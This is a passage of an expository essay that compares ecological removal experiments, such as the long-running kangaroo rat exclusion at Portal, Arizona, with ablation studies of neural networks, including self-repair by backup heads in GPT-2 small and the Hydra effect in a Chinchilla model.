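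Suppose an attention head outputs h = 3, a later component outputs m = 2 − h/2, and the logit is h + m. In the intact network, m is 0.5 and the logit is 3.5. If a researcher sets h to zero and holds m at 0.5, the logit falls by 3. If m can respond, it rises to 2 and the logit falls by only 1.5. The response of m compensates for half the direct effect, as in the two-consumer model. Here, the total effect per unit of h is the sum of a direct path with strength 1 and a path through m with strength −1/2, which gives 1/2. In the ecological model, the same figure depends on a loop between the resource and the remaining consumer.

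An experimenter can therefore choose what to measure by choosing what to freeze. Freezing everything downstream of a head, except for the final sum, gives the head's direct effect on the logits. Ordinary ablation freezes nothing and gives the total effect. Freezing only the attention patterns, as Olsson and colleagues did, lies between the two, because later heads attend to the same positions but can still pass on altered content. In a model with attention heads and no MLPs, freezing the patterns makes everything except normalisation linear, so the path sum applies almost exactly.

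Freezing the attention patterns holds more fixed than measuring the total effect does, and less than measuring the direct effect does, but its result need not fall between theirs. A head might have a direct effect of 3 on a logit, an effect of 2 through the content that later heads pass on, and an effect of −2 through changes in those heads' attention patterns. Its direct and total effects are then both 3, but freezing the patterns gives 5. Higashi and Nakajima warn ecologists about the same possibility. A total effect close to the direct effect does not show that indirect effects are small, because large ones may have cancelled each other out.

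Ordinary ablation resembles a press, because the removal stays in place while everything else responds, but neither ecological term fits a forward pass exactly. A press ends when populations have stopped changing, whereas a forward pass doesn't settle over time. It computes each component once for each token, in order. A pulse fits less well because the species recovers afterward, while an ablated head stays ablated for the whole pass. Ecologists also isolate the direct effects of a pulse by measuring before other species have reacted. A network has no corresponding moment when the logits exist but the later components have not yet responded, so the researcher has to hold those components fixed.

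The terms "press" and "pulse" fit somewhat better when a model writes a long text. Disabling a head for one token and then restoring it is similar to a pulse, because the altered token remains in the text and can influence all the tokens after it. Disabling the head for the whole text is closer to a press. But nothing guarantees that the text will return to its former course or settle into a new one.

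### When even the direction is uncertain

Ecologists could use the inverse matrix to predict the result of any press if they knew the interaction strengths, but they usually know them only roughly. In *The Indeterminacy of Ecological Interactions as Perceived through Perturbation Experiments* (1988), Peter Yodzis took the structure of real food webs, assigned plausible interaction strengths that were fixed only to within an order of magnitude, and calculated the long-term response to presses many times. Often, strengths known this roughly did not determine even whether a species would increase or decrease. *Press perturbation experiments and the indeterminacy of ecological interactions* (Attayde and Hansson, 2001) summarises his results as showing that more predators did not reliably mean fewer prey, and that it was also uncertain which species would respond most.

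Even with three species, the sign of a net effect can depend on the strengths of the direct effects. Suppose starfish eat barnacles, a direct effect with a strength of −1. Starfish also eat mussels, with a strength of −a, and mussels crowd out barnacles, with a strength of −b. The path through the mussels contributes (−a)(−b) = ab, which is positive. Ignoring any further feedback, the net effect of starfish on barnacles is ab − 1. If we know only that a and b each lie between 0.3 and 3, then ab lies between 0.09 and 9, and the net effect could be anything from −0.91 to 8. A larger web has many such paths, some positive and some negative.

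Montoya, Woodward and colleagues (2009), in *Press perturbations and indirect effects in real food webs*, repeated the calculation for nine unusually well-measured food webs from an estuary, a stream and seven soils. The predator's net effect on its prey was positive in 40 per cent of predator-prey links, mostly those where the direct effect was weak. In seven of the nine webs, species with few links had larger net effects than species with many, possibly because direct and indirect effects cancel for a well-connected species. If networks behaved similarly, the number of strong connections a head has would poorly predict the damage from ablating it, but food webs have feedback that a forward pass lacks, so this would need its own test. The team calculated all the net effects by inverting matrices, and some of the entries were estimates. For the estuary, for example, they inferred interaction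 strengths from the body sizes of predators and prey. Nobody removed a species, so the 40 per cent figure is a prediction with the same sensitivity to error that Yodzis described.

Field experiments look more orderly. Menge (1995), in *Indirect Effects in Marine Rocky Intertidal Interaction Webs*, compiled experiments from 23 habitats on rocky shores and estimated that indirect effects accounted for about 40 per cent of the change in the community after a manipulation (range 24 to 61 per cent). This figure is unrelated to the 40 per cent of links in the food webs. The share of change due to indirect effects did not increase with the number of species. Keystone predation, in which a predator helps some species by eating their competitor, made up 35 per cent of the indirect effects. Competition through a shared resource, as in the two-consumer model, made up only 2.8 per cent, though Menge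 thought the experiments may have missed some of it.

Menge concluded that indirect effects may be more predictable than theory suggests. One reason could be that the webs in the analysis included only strong interactions, which leaves fewer paths whose effects could oppose each other. Experimenters also seem to have chosen their species well, because the ones they manipulated first caused most of the indirect effects. The conclusion therefore applies better to species like starfish than to a species picked at random.

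Attayde and Hansson tested the direction of effects in a lake experiment. They put three small perch into each of four enclosures of about three cubic metres, left four others without fish, and sampled the plankton after 14 and 28 days. They compared each enclosure with fish to each one without, and used simulation to estimate how likely each effect was to be positive or negative. They classed an effect as undetermined if neither direction reached a probability of 90 per cent. Most effects fell into this class, including some of the largest, such as the strongest positive and negative responses among the algae after 14 days. The fish eat zooplankton, yet their effect on total zooplankton after 28 days was positive.

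This is weaker support for Yodzis than it may appear. With only four enclosures of each kind, ordinary variation between them could leave many effects undetermined even in a community with predictable responses. The experiment was also short by Yodzis's rule of thumb that a press should last at least twice the generation time of the longest-lived prey, which Attayde and Hansson put at some months for their system. They do usefully point out that if a species responds strongly but in opposite directions in different replicates, its average response is close to zero, and the fish will appear to have no effect on it in a standard statistical test.

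Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge*, used both simulated networks and networks based on field data. They found that predicting a community's response required very good estimates of interaction strengths even in networks with about 25 pairwise interactions. Poor estimates of strength still gave better predictions on average than knowing only which interactions were positive and which negative. A later paper, *How to predict community responses to perturbations*, gives slightly more reason for hope. It reports that larger food webs require more precise data, but that some interactions matter much more than others, so ecologists could concentrate on measuring those.

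### What remains when every weight is known

Much of this uncertainty disappears in a neural network. Even a small language model has far more than 25 interactions, but researchers can read every one of them exactly. They also don't need to invert a matrix to find the sign of the total effect. For a particular text and replacement value, they can ablate the head, run the model again and see whether the logit went up or down.

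A claim about what a head does in general is less secure, because direct effects change from one text to the next. Attention patterns depend on the text, so a connection between two heads can be strong on one text and absent on another. Similarly, Terry and colleagues stress that the entries of an interaction matrix hold only for one set of abundances, since the effect of one species on another usually depends on how many of each there are. A head that raises a logit by 1 on half the texts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average effect of zero, like a plankton species that responds in opposite directions in different enclosures. Researchers can easily address this by reporting the spread of effects across texts alongside the average.

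A separate problem is that a matrix of direct effects describes small changes, and removing a component entirely is often a large one. In the two-consumer model, the inverse matrix gave the right answer even for complete removal because the per-capita growth rates are linear. Most networks are not linear. Suppose a later neuron outputs 1 − h when h is below 1, and zero otherwise. If h is 3 in the intact network, the neuron outputs zero and small changes in h have no effect on it, so a matrix calculated for that network would show no connection. But setting h to zero makes the neuron output 1. The matrix misses this compensation even though every weight in it is correct, and only running the ablation reveals it.

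Terry and colleagues list another difficulty, higher-order interactions, in which one species changes the effect that a second has on a third, so no single number can describe the second's effect on the third. Attention has this property by design. How strongly a head attends to an earlier token depends on the product of two vectors, one calculated from each position, and different components may have contributed to each vector. The effect of changing one contribution therefore depends on the other. Measuring such interactions soon becomes impractical for ecologists because the number of combinations grows so quickly. Network researchers can test many more combinations, but not all of them.

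Researchers can calculate a total effect in a fraction of a second without knowing how it came about. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads followed by an MLP. At each layer, a path can go through one of the heads or skip them all, and can then go through the MLP or skip it. That makes 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26¹², or nearly 10¹⁷, paths through the model, too many to examine individually, even before counting the ways heads move information between tokens. MLPs are also nonlinear, so the contributions of paths through them do not simply add up.

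### Lumped and missing parts

Bender, Case and Gilpin warned that press experiments are especially easy to misread when ecologists lump several species into one group or leave some out of the analysis. The two-consumer model illustrates both problems.

Imagine an ecologist who has never noticed C2. After the removal of C1, this ecologist sees the resource rise by 1.5 and concludes that each unit of C1 was holding it down by half a unit, when the direct effect was a full unit. The measurement is correct and only its interpretation as a direct effect is wrong. One can also work out what the missing species does to the equations. Once C2 has settled it equals R − 1, and substituting this into the first equation gives

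dR/dt = R(11 − 2R − C1).

The resource now appears to limit itself twice as strongly as it actually does. This shorter equation predicts the correct equilibrium both with and without C1, so data from a press would not reveal that anything was missing. The equation would fail on a shore without C2, or before C2 has adjusted. Taylor, in *The hidden complexity of simple models*, raises this as a general concern about ecological theory, because populations that a model leaves out continue to change on their own and affect the ones it includes.

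Lumping all the grazers together as C causes a different error. When the two species are equally numerous, the group's per-capita growth rate is R − 1 − C/2, because each animal competes only with its own species. A model built on that equation treats removing C1 as the loss of three interchangeable grazers and predicts a full recovery to C = 6 and R = 4. But the removal changes the make-up of the group. All the survivors now compete with each other, so the coefficient on C, which the model treats as fixed, rises from 1/2 to 1. The growth rate becomes R − 1 − C, and the remaining species stops at 4.5, leaving R at 5.5.

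Yet lumping can also make results more reliable. In the lake experiment, the direction of the fish's effects was clearer for broad groups of plankton than for single genera. Total phytoplankton increased with fish at both sampling dates, while the response of most individual genera was undetermined. When some members of a group increase and others decrease, the total can be steadier than any of them, but a claim about the total is less specific.

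Researchers who ablate networks choose between similar levels of detail. They can remove a neuron, a head, or a whole layer with all its heads and its MLP. The choice matters little when calculating direct effects, because all components add their outputs to the residual stream. Before normalisation, a layer's direct effect is the sum of the direct effects of its heads and its MLP. Total effects don't add up in this way. If the head and the later component in the earlier example belonged to the same layer, removing the layer would lower the logit by 3.5, whereas removing the head alone lowers it by 1.5. An experimenter who removed only whole layers would not see that one component had been compensating for the other. Heads within one layer are simpler, because they all receive the same input and cannot respond to each other during that step.

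Smaller units are not automatically better. Terry and colleagues point out that members of a single species differ in genes, behaviour and stage of life, and that one number for "the effect of species j on species i" averages over those differences. Similarly, a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and a head can do different jobs on different texts. The network's design specifies exactly where a neuron or head ends, whereas an ecologist has to decide where a population ends. But the network's functions may not follow the boundaries in its design.

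Leaving components out of the analysis is less dangerous in a network than on a shore. A researcher who traces only the attention heads may attribute to a head some of the effect of an MLP that responds to it, just as the ecologist above confused C1's direct effect with its net effect. But the MLP is in the model's code, so the researcher can freeze it and repeat the ablation, while the ecologist would first have to discover that C2 exists.

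## Compensation over years, and through retraining

In the two-consumer model, the second grazer already lives alongside the first and compensates for half of the loss within about one unit of time. Real communities can take decades to respond, and the species that compensates may not live at the site when the removal begins. A network with fixed weights has no such slow response. To see one, researchers have to train the network further after the removal, or remove the part before training ends.

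### Three reasons for finding no effect

Suppose ecologists remove one of two bee species from a meadow, and the flowers set as many seeds as before. Ecologists would call seed production resistant, meaning that it barely changes under a disturbance. The reason may be redundancy, where other parts already do the same job. Perhaps each species was already visiting every flower, and one visit is enough. It may instead be compensation, where the two species had been dividing the flowers between them and the remaining one made more visits once its competitor had gone. Or perhaps the flowers pollinate themselves and the seed count never depended on bees.

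The seed count is the same in all three cases, so the ecologists have to measure something else. They can count the remaining species' visits, which change only if that species is compensating. If the visits haven't changed, they can remove both species to separate the other two explanations. If the bees were redundant, the flowers will produce no seeds once both species are gone.

The same distinction applies to ablation. In Mueller's example, two neurons push a third onto the flat part of a logistic curve. The two are redundant, and neither changes its output when the other is ablated. A head that writes a larger output after another head is ablated is compensating.

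Some ecologists use "redundancy" more broadly. In *Maintenance of community function through compensation breaks down over time*, Diaz and Ernest (2022) apply it to species that perform similar functions and could therefore make up for each other's loss. Redundancy in this sense makes compensation possible and can appear or disappear as conditions change.

*Compensatory responses can alter the form of the biodiversity–function relation curve* distinguishes compensation through increases in the number of individuals, in their total biomass, and in how much each individual processes. Only the last has an obvious counterpart in a network with fixed weights, where a neuron can output a larger value but the number of neurons can't increase.

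### The missing kangaroo rats

In 1977, James Brown and his colleagues began an experiment in the Chihuahuan Desert near Portal, Arizona. They fenced 24 plots, each 50 metres by 50 metres, and cut gates in the fences. The gates on some plots are too small for kangaroo rats, the largest seed-eating rodents there and the dominant competitors, but let smaller rodents come and go. Control plots have larger gates that admit every species. Researchers trap, identify and weigh the rodents each month. This press removal had lasted more than 42 years by 2020.

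The team compares plots by energy use, because counting animals treats a mouse and a kangaroo rat as equal. They estimate the metabolic rate of an animal weighing m grams as 5.69 × m^0.75. By this formula, an 80-gram rodent uses about twice as much energy as a 30-gram one, although it weighs almost three times as much. The choice of measure affected the conclusions even on the control plots. *Zero Sum, the Niche, and Metacommunities* (Ernest, Brown and colleagues, 2008) reports that the average weight of rodents at the site fell from about 80 to 30 grams, while their number almost doubled and their total energy use showed no long-term trend. The species tended to rise and fall together when measured by head count, but increases in some species offset decreases in others when measured by energy use.

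For a long time the smaller rodents used, on average, only 14 per cent of the energy that removing the kangaroo rats had made available. Strong effects on the vegetation took over a decade to appear. Twelve years into the experiment, tall grasses had become about three times as dense on the removal plots, and rodent species typical of arid grassland had moved in. Effects like these led ecologists to call kangaroo rats a "keystone guild". *Effects of kangaroo rat exclusion on vegetation structure and plant species diversity* suggests that the grasses benefited from less digging and from the survival of more large seeds. It also reports that summer annuals other than grasses were more diverse where kangaroo rats were present, but leaves open whether the animals caused this directly or only by keeping the grass down.

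Then in 1995 the pocket mouse *Chaetodipus baileyi* reached the site for the first time. It is much closer in size to a kangaroo rat than the other small seed-eaters are. It probably took 18 years to arrive because the nearest population recorded before the experiment was 15 kilometres away. By 1999 this species alone was using nearly 80 per cent as much energy on the removal plots as kangaroo rats were on the controls. Ernest and Brown (2001), in *Delayed compensation for missing keystone species by colonization*, concluded that it had compensated "almost completely".

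They were writing near the peak. Diaz and Ernest returned to the question with data from February 1988 to January 2020, using four control plots and four removal plots whose treatment had stayed the same. They calculated

compensation = (S_removal − S_control) / K_control

where S is the energy used by the small seed-eaters on each kind of plot and K is the energy used by kangaroo rats on the controls. A value of 100 per cent would mean that the small species had taken up everything the kangaroo rats would have used. Diaz and Ernest also compared the total energy use of the two kinds of plot, which is a different quantity. Their averages for three periods were:

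| Period | Kangaroo rats' share of energy use on control plots | Compensation on removal plots | Total energy use, removal plots relative to controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1997 | 92% | 18% | 30% |
| 1997–2010 | about 70% | 58% | 71% |
| 2010–2020 | about 70% | 28% | 50% |

Compensation had looked almost complete, but it averaged 58 per cent over 13 years and then fell by half. The pocket mouse's share of energy use on the removal plots dropped from 72 to 26 per cent around 2010, and no other small species made up the difference. Its decline followed a period of poor plant growth, and two severe droughts came in the decade afterwards. Diaz and Ernest don't claim to know the immediate cause, but they suggest that the site was always marginal for a mouse that prefers shrubbier ground, and that conditions had suited it only for a while.

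On the control plots, the same mouse accounted for only 11 per cent of energy use even in its best years, so it was a backup for the kangaroo rats. Researchers who removed kangaroo rats in 1977 and watched for a decade could not have found this backup, because the mouse was not at the site then. Researchers who began a removal experiment after 2010 might not have found an effective backup either, although the mouse still lived there.

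The table contains a puzzle. Compensation in the last decade was not significantly higher than before 1997, yet the removal plots used 50 per cent as much energy as the controls instead of 30. The explanation is that kangaroo rats had become less important on the control plots. Write k for their share of energy use there and q for compensation. The removal plots lose k and regain qk, so their relative energy use is

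1 − k(1 − q).

For 2010–2020 this gives 1 − 0.70 × 0.72, or 50 per cent. The same compensation would have given only 34 per cent with the kangaroo rats' original share of 92 per cent. (For the first period the formula gives 25 per cent, not 30, because the published averages are separate statistical estimates.) The habitat had been changing from grassland to shrubs, which probably gave small rodents more of the sheltered ground they prefer, whether or not kangaroo rats were present.

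Here k is the part's contribution, called c earlier, and qk is the amount the other parts make up, called r. The effect of a removal can shrink because r has risen or because c has fallen, and the difference between treated and control plots alone isn't enough to tell which happened. The Portal researchers could tell because they identified every animal on both kinds of plot.

Power, Tilman and colleagues (1996), in *Challenges in the Quest for Keystones*, recommend running a removal experiment long enough for indirect effects to show. The advice is sound, but the answer kept changing at Portal. An ecologist accurately describing the years measured so far would have reported in 1990 that other rodents could not replace kangaroo rats, in 2000 that a single species nearly could, and in 2020 that it no longer did.

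Compensation between less closely related animals can be just as temporary. In a separate desert experiment, *An experimental study of competition between seed-eating desert rodents and ants* found 71 per cent more ant colonies on plots without rodents than on control plots. On plots without ants, rodents increased by 20 per cent in number and 29 per cent in biomass. The two groups eat many of the same seeds, so each appeared to compensate for the other's absence. But the ants later declined on the rodent-free plots relative to the controls, probably because large-seeded annual plants multiplied once no rodents were eating their seeds, and crowded out the small-seeded plants that ants rely on. Davidson, Inouye and Brown (1984), in *Granivory in a Desert Ecosystem*, presented evidence that rodents indirectly help ants, the opposite of what the early counts suggested.

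### When the disturbance hits every species

Compensation at Portal was possible because the gates excluded only kangaroo rats. Acid in a lake affects many species at once. For *Compensatory dynamics in planktonic community responses to pH perturbations* (2000), Klug, Fischer and colleagues hung nine plastic bags in Trout Lake, Wisconsin, each holding about 2,000 litres of water and plankton. For six weeks they kept three bags at the lake's natural pH of 8.1 and three at 4.7, about 2,500 times as acidic. They alternated the other three between the two levels. The constant low pH was a press and the alternation was a series of pulses, both applied to the water instead of to a species.

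To detect compensation, they divided the variance of a group's total biomass by the sum of the variances of its member species. If one species falls from 4 to 3 to 2 while another rises from 2 to 3 to 4, the total stays at 6, so its variance and the ratio are both zero. If both fall from 4 to 3 to 2, the total goes from 8 to 6 to 4 and the ratio is 2. Species that vary independently give a ratio of 1, so a lower ratio suggests compensation.

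Klug and colleagues found few cases of compensation, though it could be strong where it occurred. Their statistical models showed competition between species, so compensation was possible. But a competitor can't take advantage of another species' decline if the acid is harming it too. The bags may also have made compensation less likely because they were closed to the lake, so no acid-tolerant species could move in from outside, as the pocket mouse did at Portal.

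A longer experiment in an open lake can give a different result. Researchers began acidifying Lake 223 in northwestern Ontario in 1976 and lowered its pH from 6.7 to 5.1. One species of the water flea *Daphnia* disappeared. Another, first recorded there in 1980, became abundant, and the total biomass of water fleas and their relatives rose. This resembles the pocket mouse's arrival, but the evidence that the newcomer was compensating for the lost species is weaker. Acid-tolerant species could have increased because the water now suited them, whether or not a competitor had gone. At Portal, plots with and without kangaroo rats had the same weather, and the pocket mouse was far more common on the plots without them.

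Acidification also has more than one effect. After a similar experiment on Little Rock Lake in Wisconsin, Frost, Montz and colleagues (1999) reported in *Multiple stresses from a single agent* that they could not usually trace the changes in the lake's organisms to direct effects of the acid. The lake had also changed in several other ways, each of which could count as a separate stress. Frost, Fischer and colleagues (2006) found in *Trajectories of zooplankton recovery in the little rock lake whole-lake acidification experiment* that the zooplankton had fully recovered a decade after the acid additions stopped, but that about 40 per cent of the species had lagged behind.

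A network ablation is normally much more like the Portal fences than the acid, because it targets chosen components. Reducing the precision of every weight, or adding noise throughout the network, would be more like acidification. If performance then collapsed, that would not show that the network lacked backups, because the treatment would have damaged them too.

### Removal followed by learning

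The closest network counterpart to the Portal experiment is probably to remove a component and then retrain the network. Retraining changes the weights, so the remaining components can take on functions they did not perform before, and researchers can follow the change over thousands of training steps. Unlike the Portal site, which was colonised from 15 kilometres away, a network does not gain new components on its own, so any replacement has to come from existing ones unless someone adds more.

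Training adjusts a network's weights specifically to reduce an error, whereas the pocket mouse restored the rodent community's energy use only as a by-product of feeding itself. A network should therefore recover more reliably than a rodent community, at least on the measure it is trained on. But it may recover by a different method, one that fails on other inputs. The pocket mouse replaced most of the kangaroo rats' energy use under one set of conditions and much less under another, which is a reason to test a retrained network on texts unlike those it was retrained on.

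The timing of the removal determines what can respond, and so what a small effect would mean:

| When the component is missing | What can respond | What a small effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| During a forward pass, after training | The outputs of later components | The trained network can manage without it on those inputs |
| During further training as well | The weights of the remaining components | The rest can learn to manage without it |
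| For a limited period of the original training | Learning during that period and afterwards | Its temporary absence does no lasting harm |
| Throughout the original training | The whole course of learning | The network can learn the task without it |

A component may do a great deal in the original network even if removing it at any of these times has only a small effect. A small effect from removing it throughout training is especially weak evidence about its original role, because the experiment produces a different network. Leavitt and Morcos's experiment, which penalized class-selective neurons during training, has this limitation and does not show how much an ordinary network uses such neurons.

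Measuring recovery through further training requires a control, which is an intact copy of the network given the same training. A network might answer 90 per cent of questions correctly, fall to 60 per cent after an ablation, and climb back to 85 per cent with further training. If the intact network would have reached 93 per cent with that training, the remaining deficit is 8 points, rather than the 5 points found by comparing with the original score. The control plots at Portal also kept changing, so a comparison with their condition in 1977 would have confused the effect of the fences with the spread of shrubs. Repeating the training with different random starting weights would serve the same purpose as replicate plots in the desert.

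One way to intervene during training is to clamp activations, which means holding chosen ones at set values throughout training. Singh and colleagues (2024) did this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using small transformers learning from synthetic data. This is a press on the learning process, and it let them separate three sub-circuits that have to develop before an induction head can form. Ablating a finished induction head can show that it depends on a partner head, but not which of the two has to develop first or what delays them.

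Angelica Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied language models that learn to fill in missing words. Some attention heads in these models come to link grammatically related words, and the researchers varied how long they suppressed this syntactic attention during training. When they suppressed it for a long time, the models developed another strategy but not normal grammatical abilities. Suppressing it for only a short time, however, improved the final model. They interpret this as competition, in which syntactic attention holds back other useful strategies while it is developing. If so, short and long removals can have opposite effects on model quality, much as the ants first gained and then lost from the absence of rodents.

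Retraining can also correct for a flaw in ordinary ablation. Hooker and colleagues (2019) developed a method called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to test techniques that rank the pixels of an image by importance. They deleted the pixels a technique ranked highest from both training and test images, then trained a new network on the altered training images. Without retraining, accuracy might fall merely because the network was never trained on images with missing pixels. Because the new network is trained on such images, a fall in accuracy is better evidence that the deleted pixels carried useful information.

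However, the new network can also learn to use other pixels that carry the same information, so the original network may have relied on the deleted pixels even if accuracy holds up. ROAR removes inputs rather than components, but the same reasoning applies to removing an attention head. Retraining reduces the damage caused by an unfamiliar replacement value but increases the opportunity for compensation, so the two effects need separate measurements.

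### Competing representations in a small network

One study applied an ecological model to training directly. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, trained small networks on modular addition, which is addition that wraps round after a fixed number p, as hours do on a clock. Such networks learn to place the numbers around circles. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles. A circle of frequency k puts the number t at the point

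(cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p)).

For p = 59 there are 29 different circles. The random vectors that represent the numbers before training contain traces of all of them, but usually only three to five survive training. Ding and colleagues treat the circles as species, the strength of each circle in the vectors as its population, and the number of dimensions in the vectors as the available resources. More circles did survive when the vectors had more dimensions.

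Some of their experiments amount to removals before or during training. In one, they froze the number vectors at their random starting values and trained only the rest of the network. Success depended on the number of dimensions, d. To read a perfect circle off the frozen vectors, the network needs one weighting of the d dimensions that gives the right cosine for all p numbers, and another that gives the right sine. Each weighting has d unknowns and must satisfy p equations, so a solution generally exists when d is at least p. With p = 59, the error on new sums was sharply lower once d passed 59. The rest of the network could make up for a part that never learned, if that part's random contents were rich enough.

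In another experiment, they strengthened or weakened a single circle before training, then trained the network without further changes. Circles made much stronger than the rest survived almost every time, while those made much weaker rarely did. Without this intervention, a circle's initial strength and its survival rate correlated at 0.85. They also set two circles to substantial strengths and all the others to one millionth. The stronger of the two always survived, but the network sometimes revived one of the nearly absent circles instead of keeping the second-strongest.

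These changes are pulses, since nothing kept the weakened circles weak once training began. They can show that a good start helps a circle, but not whether the network could have learned the task with that circle permanently excluded. Testing that would require suppressing the circle at every training step, much as the Portal fences continually keep out kangaroo rats.

The surviving circles also depend on each other. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one, the network could not do the addition. With two circles its error was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. Ablating the finished network shows that the circles cooperate, but not that they competed to survive training.

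Ding and colleagues first tried to describe the competition with a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard ecological model of interacting populations. In their version, the rate of change of each circle's strength depends on the strengths of all the circles and on the products of every pair. With 29 circles, each equation has 29 + 435 = 464 coefficients to estimate. The equations matched the measured rates of change almost perfectly, but they were overfitted. When Ding and colleagues used them to calculate a whole training run, small errors accumulated and the calculation became unstable.

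A simpler equation without the products worked better:

dx_i/dt = Σ α_ij x_j + b_i

Here x_i is the strength of circle i, α_ij is the effect of circle j on it, and b_i is a constant. A version in which most of the α_ij were zero still reproduced the training runs reasonably well. The effects between circles were positive in some pairs and negative in others.

Dropping the products makes the model less ecological than the title suggests. In the standard Lotka–Volterra equations, every term in a species' growth contains that species' own density, so a species that reaches zero stays there until individuals arrive from elsewhere. In the linear equation, a circle at zero can start to grow because of b_i or the other circles. This suits a network, since training can rebuild a representation from nothing, and it may be why nearly absent circles could revive. Deleting a circle once in a removal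 experiment therefore doesn't guarantee that it will stay at zero.

The linear equation has the same form as the one behind the press formula, so it could in principle predict where the other circles would settle if someone held one of them at zero throughout training. That would be a demanding test of the ecological analogy, because a good fit to undisturbed training doesn't show that the coefficients represent causal effects. But the sparse version might not allow a reliable prediction, because its matrix of coefficients has no natural inverse, and Ding and colleagues had to add a tiny number along the diagonal to obtain one. They chose modular addition because its representations are unusually well understood, whereas in a language model researchers would first have to decide what to count as a species.

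## Compensation within a single forward pass of a language model

Networks can also compensate within a single forward pass, without retraining. Researchers came across the best-documented case of this self-repair while studying how GPT-2 small predicts who receives a drink in a sentence.

### Three heads and their backups

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, call this task indirect object identification. They generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit margin, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. Over 100,000 sentences, the model preferred the correct name 99.3 per cent of the time, and the margin averaged 3.56. A margin of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other.

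A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced this procedure to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of them detect the repeated name, and others keep later heads from attending to it. Three "name movers" then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and then by position within the layer, both counting from zero. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

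They then ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar of the sentence but removes the information about which name occurs twice. To their surprise, the model could still do the task, and the margin fell by only 5 per cent. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a somewhat larger drop from removing the same heads, 0.28 from a starting margin of 2.57, or 11 per cent.

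When Wang and colleagues searched again for heads that directly raised the margin, they found eight "backup name movers". *Conditional Co-Ablation* puts the combined direct contribution of these eight heads at 0.57 in the intact model and 1.68 after the removal. Freezing them at their original outputs lowered the margin by another 0.57, which is good evidence that the backups are responsible for part of the repair. Oddly, this drop was only about half of the 1.11 increase in their direct contribution. Other components may have compensated for the freeze, or the final normalisation may have been magnifying the backups' outputs, which freezing those outputs would not undo.

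The term "backup" fits some of the eight heads better than others. Wang and colleagues selected them by the size of their direct effect after the removal, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Four behave much like name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two attend mainly to the repeated name. Two of the eight, heads 9.0 and 9.7, cannot respond to the removal because they are in the same layer as the earliest name movers and compute their outputs before any name mover's output can reach them. Their effect on the logits can grow only if something later in the network amplifies it.

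Unlike the pocket mouse at Portal, the backup heads were all present before the removal, and they responded without any change to their weights.

### Heads that suppress the answer

Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the correct name in the intact model. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and suggested that they might help the model hedge. After the name movers were ablated, 11.10 lowered that logit less, and 10.7 raised it.

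McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" because the word has already occurred. Head 10.7 responds to that prediction by attending to the earlier "love" and lowering its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The researchers tested this account by deleting everything the head does except copy suppression, and 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions survived. They also found from the weights that, for about 85 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most.

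This explains the head's behaviour on the name task. The name movers raise the logit of "Mary", so 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers it. Without the name movers, "Mary" is predicted less strongly and 10.7 suppresses it less. McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's contribution before and after the removal and added up the changes. The two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the total, so a large part of the repair came from heads suppressing the answer less.

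Backup heads attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more once the name movers have been removed. It is less clear what they respond to. When researchers removed the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the correct name's score, most backup heads hardly changed, so some other part of that output must be suppressing them.

Higashi and Nakajima's pest-control example is loosely parallel, though this is an inference that these papers do not draw. Backup heads are like animals that eat the crop the dead pests have left. Negative heads are like the pest's predators, because both have less effect when what they act on becomes scarce. The two cases differ in that the pest population itself recovers, whereas an ablated head stays ablated and only the logit recovers.

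### Removing whole layers from a larger model

GPT-2 small was already old and small in 2022, and the name task is narrow. McGrath and colleagues looked for the same effect in a model more than 50 times as large, with 7 billion parameters, from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They tested it on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and applied resample ablation to an entire attention layer or MLP at a time. They used 15 replacement prompts because the result varied considerably with the choice of replacement.

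For each layer, they compared the direct and total effects on the logit of the model's preferred token. The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers, although it might be expected to be at least as large because later layers also lose an input they may need.

To find out why, the researchers recalculated the direct effect of every later layer in the ablated model. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. Several MLPs that had been suppressing the preferred token now suppressed it less. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

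For each attention layer, McGrath and colleagues plotted the layer's direct effect on each prompt against the total change in later layers after its removal, and fitted a straight line. At layer 23 of 32, the line explained 92 per cent of the variance, which measures how predictable the response was, not its size. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Removing a layer that had contributed 2 logits would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.6. The 70 per cent figure is the same kind of ratio as r divided by c, which Diaz and Ernest calculated for the desert rodents.

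The relationship was weak at both ends of the network. Early layers have almost no direct effect on the logits for later layers to replace, and the last layers have few layers after them that could compensate. The kind of compensation also changed with depth. In earlier layers more of it came from attention, but at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLPs suppressing the token less than they had before the ablation. The 92 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence that one attention layer takes over from another, which is what the name "Hydra" suggests.

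The experiment also tested an explanation for self-repair. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups exist because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend too much on any of them. The Chinchilla model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair.

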